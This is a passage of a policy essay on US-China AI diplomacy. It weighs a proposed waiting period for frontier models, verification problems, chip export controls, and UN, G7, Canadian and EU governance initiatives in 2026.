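To estimate how much such a wait would shrink the American lead, suppose for simplicity that American companies build a much stronger model every six months and stop all work on the next one during the wait. A 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to nine months, so after a year the companies would be four months behind where they would otherwise have been. With a 60-day wait, they would be three months behind. If China kept its usual pace, an eight-month lead would last two years with the longer wait and about two years and eight months with the shorter one. The real delay should be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But it will approach these figures if the strongest models come to do most of the research, and cycles shorter than six months would increase it.

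The proposal therefore offers a partial answer to Vance. The United States could move first by a few months, see what China does, and stop if China only used the time to catch up. This resembles Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small steps. But Beijing has no way to observe the wait, because it concerns how a company uses a model inside its own laboratory, which even American regulators find hard to monitor. A model released three months late also looks much like one delayed by technical trouble. Evaluators inside the laboratories would know the difference, but they would be accountable to Washington.

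David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually at the expense of smaller competitors, according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks has a point about the cost of inspections and paperwork. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait applies to whoever has just built the strongest model. A proposal that serves a company's interests may or may not make anyone safer, but that self-interest is a good reason for legislators to consult people outside the companies about the details.

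### Chinese answers

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate while objecting to American controls. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He proposed that they work together to prevent the misuse of AI, but did not propose slowing its development. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop China from catching up.

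The Fudan University analysis is blunter about what China would count as good faith, calling advanced chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". This is a bargaining position, since looser controls would help China whether or not its leaders cared about safety, but it is also partly true. Granting or refusing an export licence requires a country to give something up and is fairly easy to observe, unlike a statement about human control. The analysis adds that Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden functions in chips that pass through the United States for testing. If so, they are unlikely to trust an American-made device that monitors their data centres.

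Each side attributes the other's interest in talks to weakness. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this was also why China wanted to discuss guardrails. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July.

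A government can use either explanation to tell its public that it is negotiating from strength, so neither is good evidence of what officials believe in private. Both also make limits harder to propose, because if only the weaker side wants them, a government that proposes one appears to admit that it is behind. The claim that China supports AI rules only because it intends to cheat also makes it harder for Washington to propose limits.

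### Attempts by everyone else

Other governments have tried to bring the two rivals into wider talks, and the United Nations has the most inclusive forum. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The Secretary-General called there for a global system of governance. Eleven days later, at the Shanghai conference, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. China risks little by supporting such rules as long as the United States blocks them, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors.

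The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has had a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI since 2023. G7 members can agree more easily than UN members, partly because the G7 doesn't include China. The code can bring American, European and Japanese practice closer together, but it doesn't give the US government a way to check whether a laboratory in Beijing is following the same precautions.

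Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, once chaired. The financial board includes China and the United States. It coordinates national regulators, who apply the standards at home, but has no power to bind its members. A similar board for AI would suit governments that want to keep control of their own rules, and regulators could use it to compare tests and incidents. But financial regulators have a strong reason to want sound banks abroad, because banks in different countries lend to one another and can fail together. Governments that see AI as a source of military power have less reason to help a rival's laboratories, except where they fear the same accident or terrorists.

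The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterm elections in November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. It can contribute more than most because the AI Act already lets it examine American models sold in Europe. The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI at home, but only the president can negotiate a pact. About two weeks after the elections, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.
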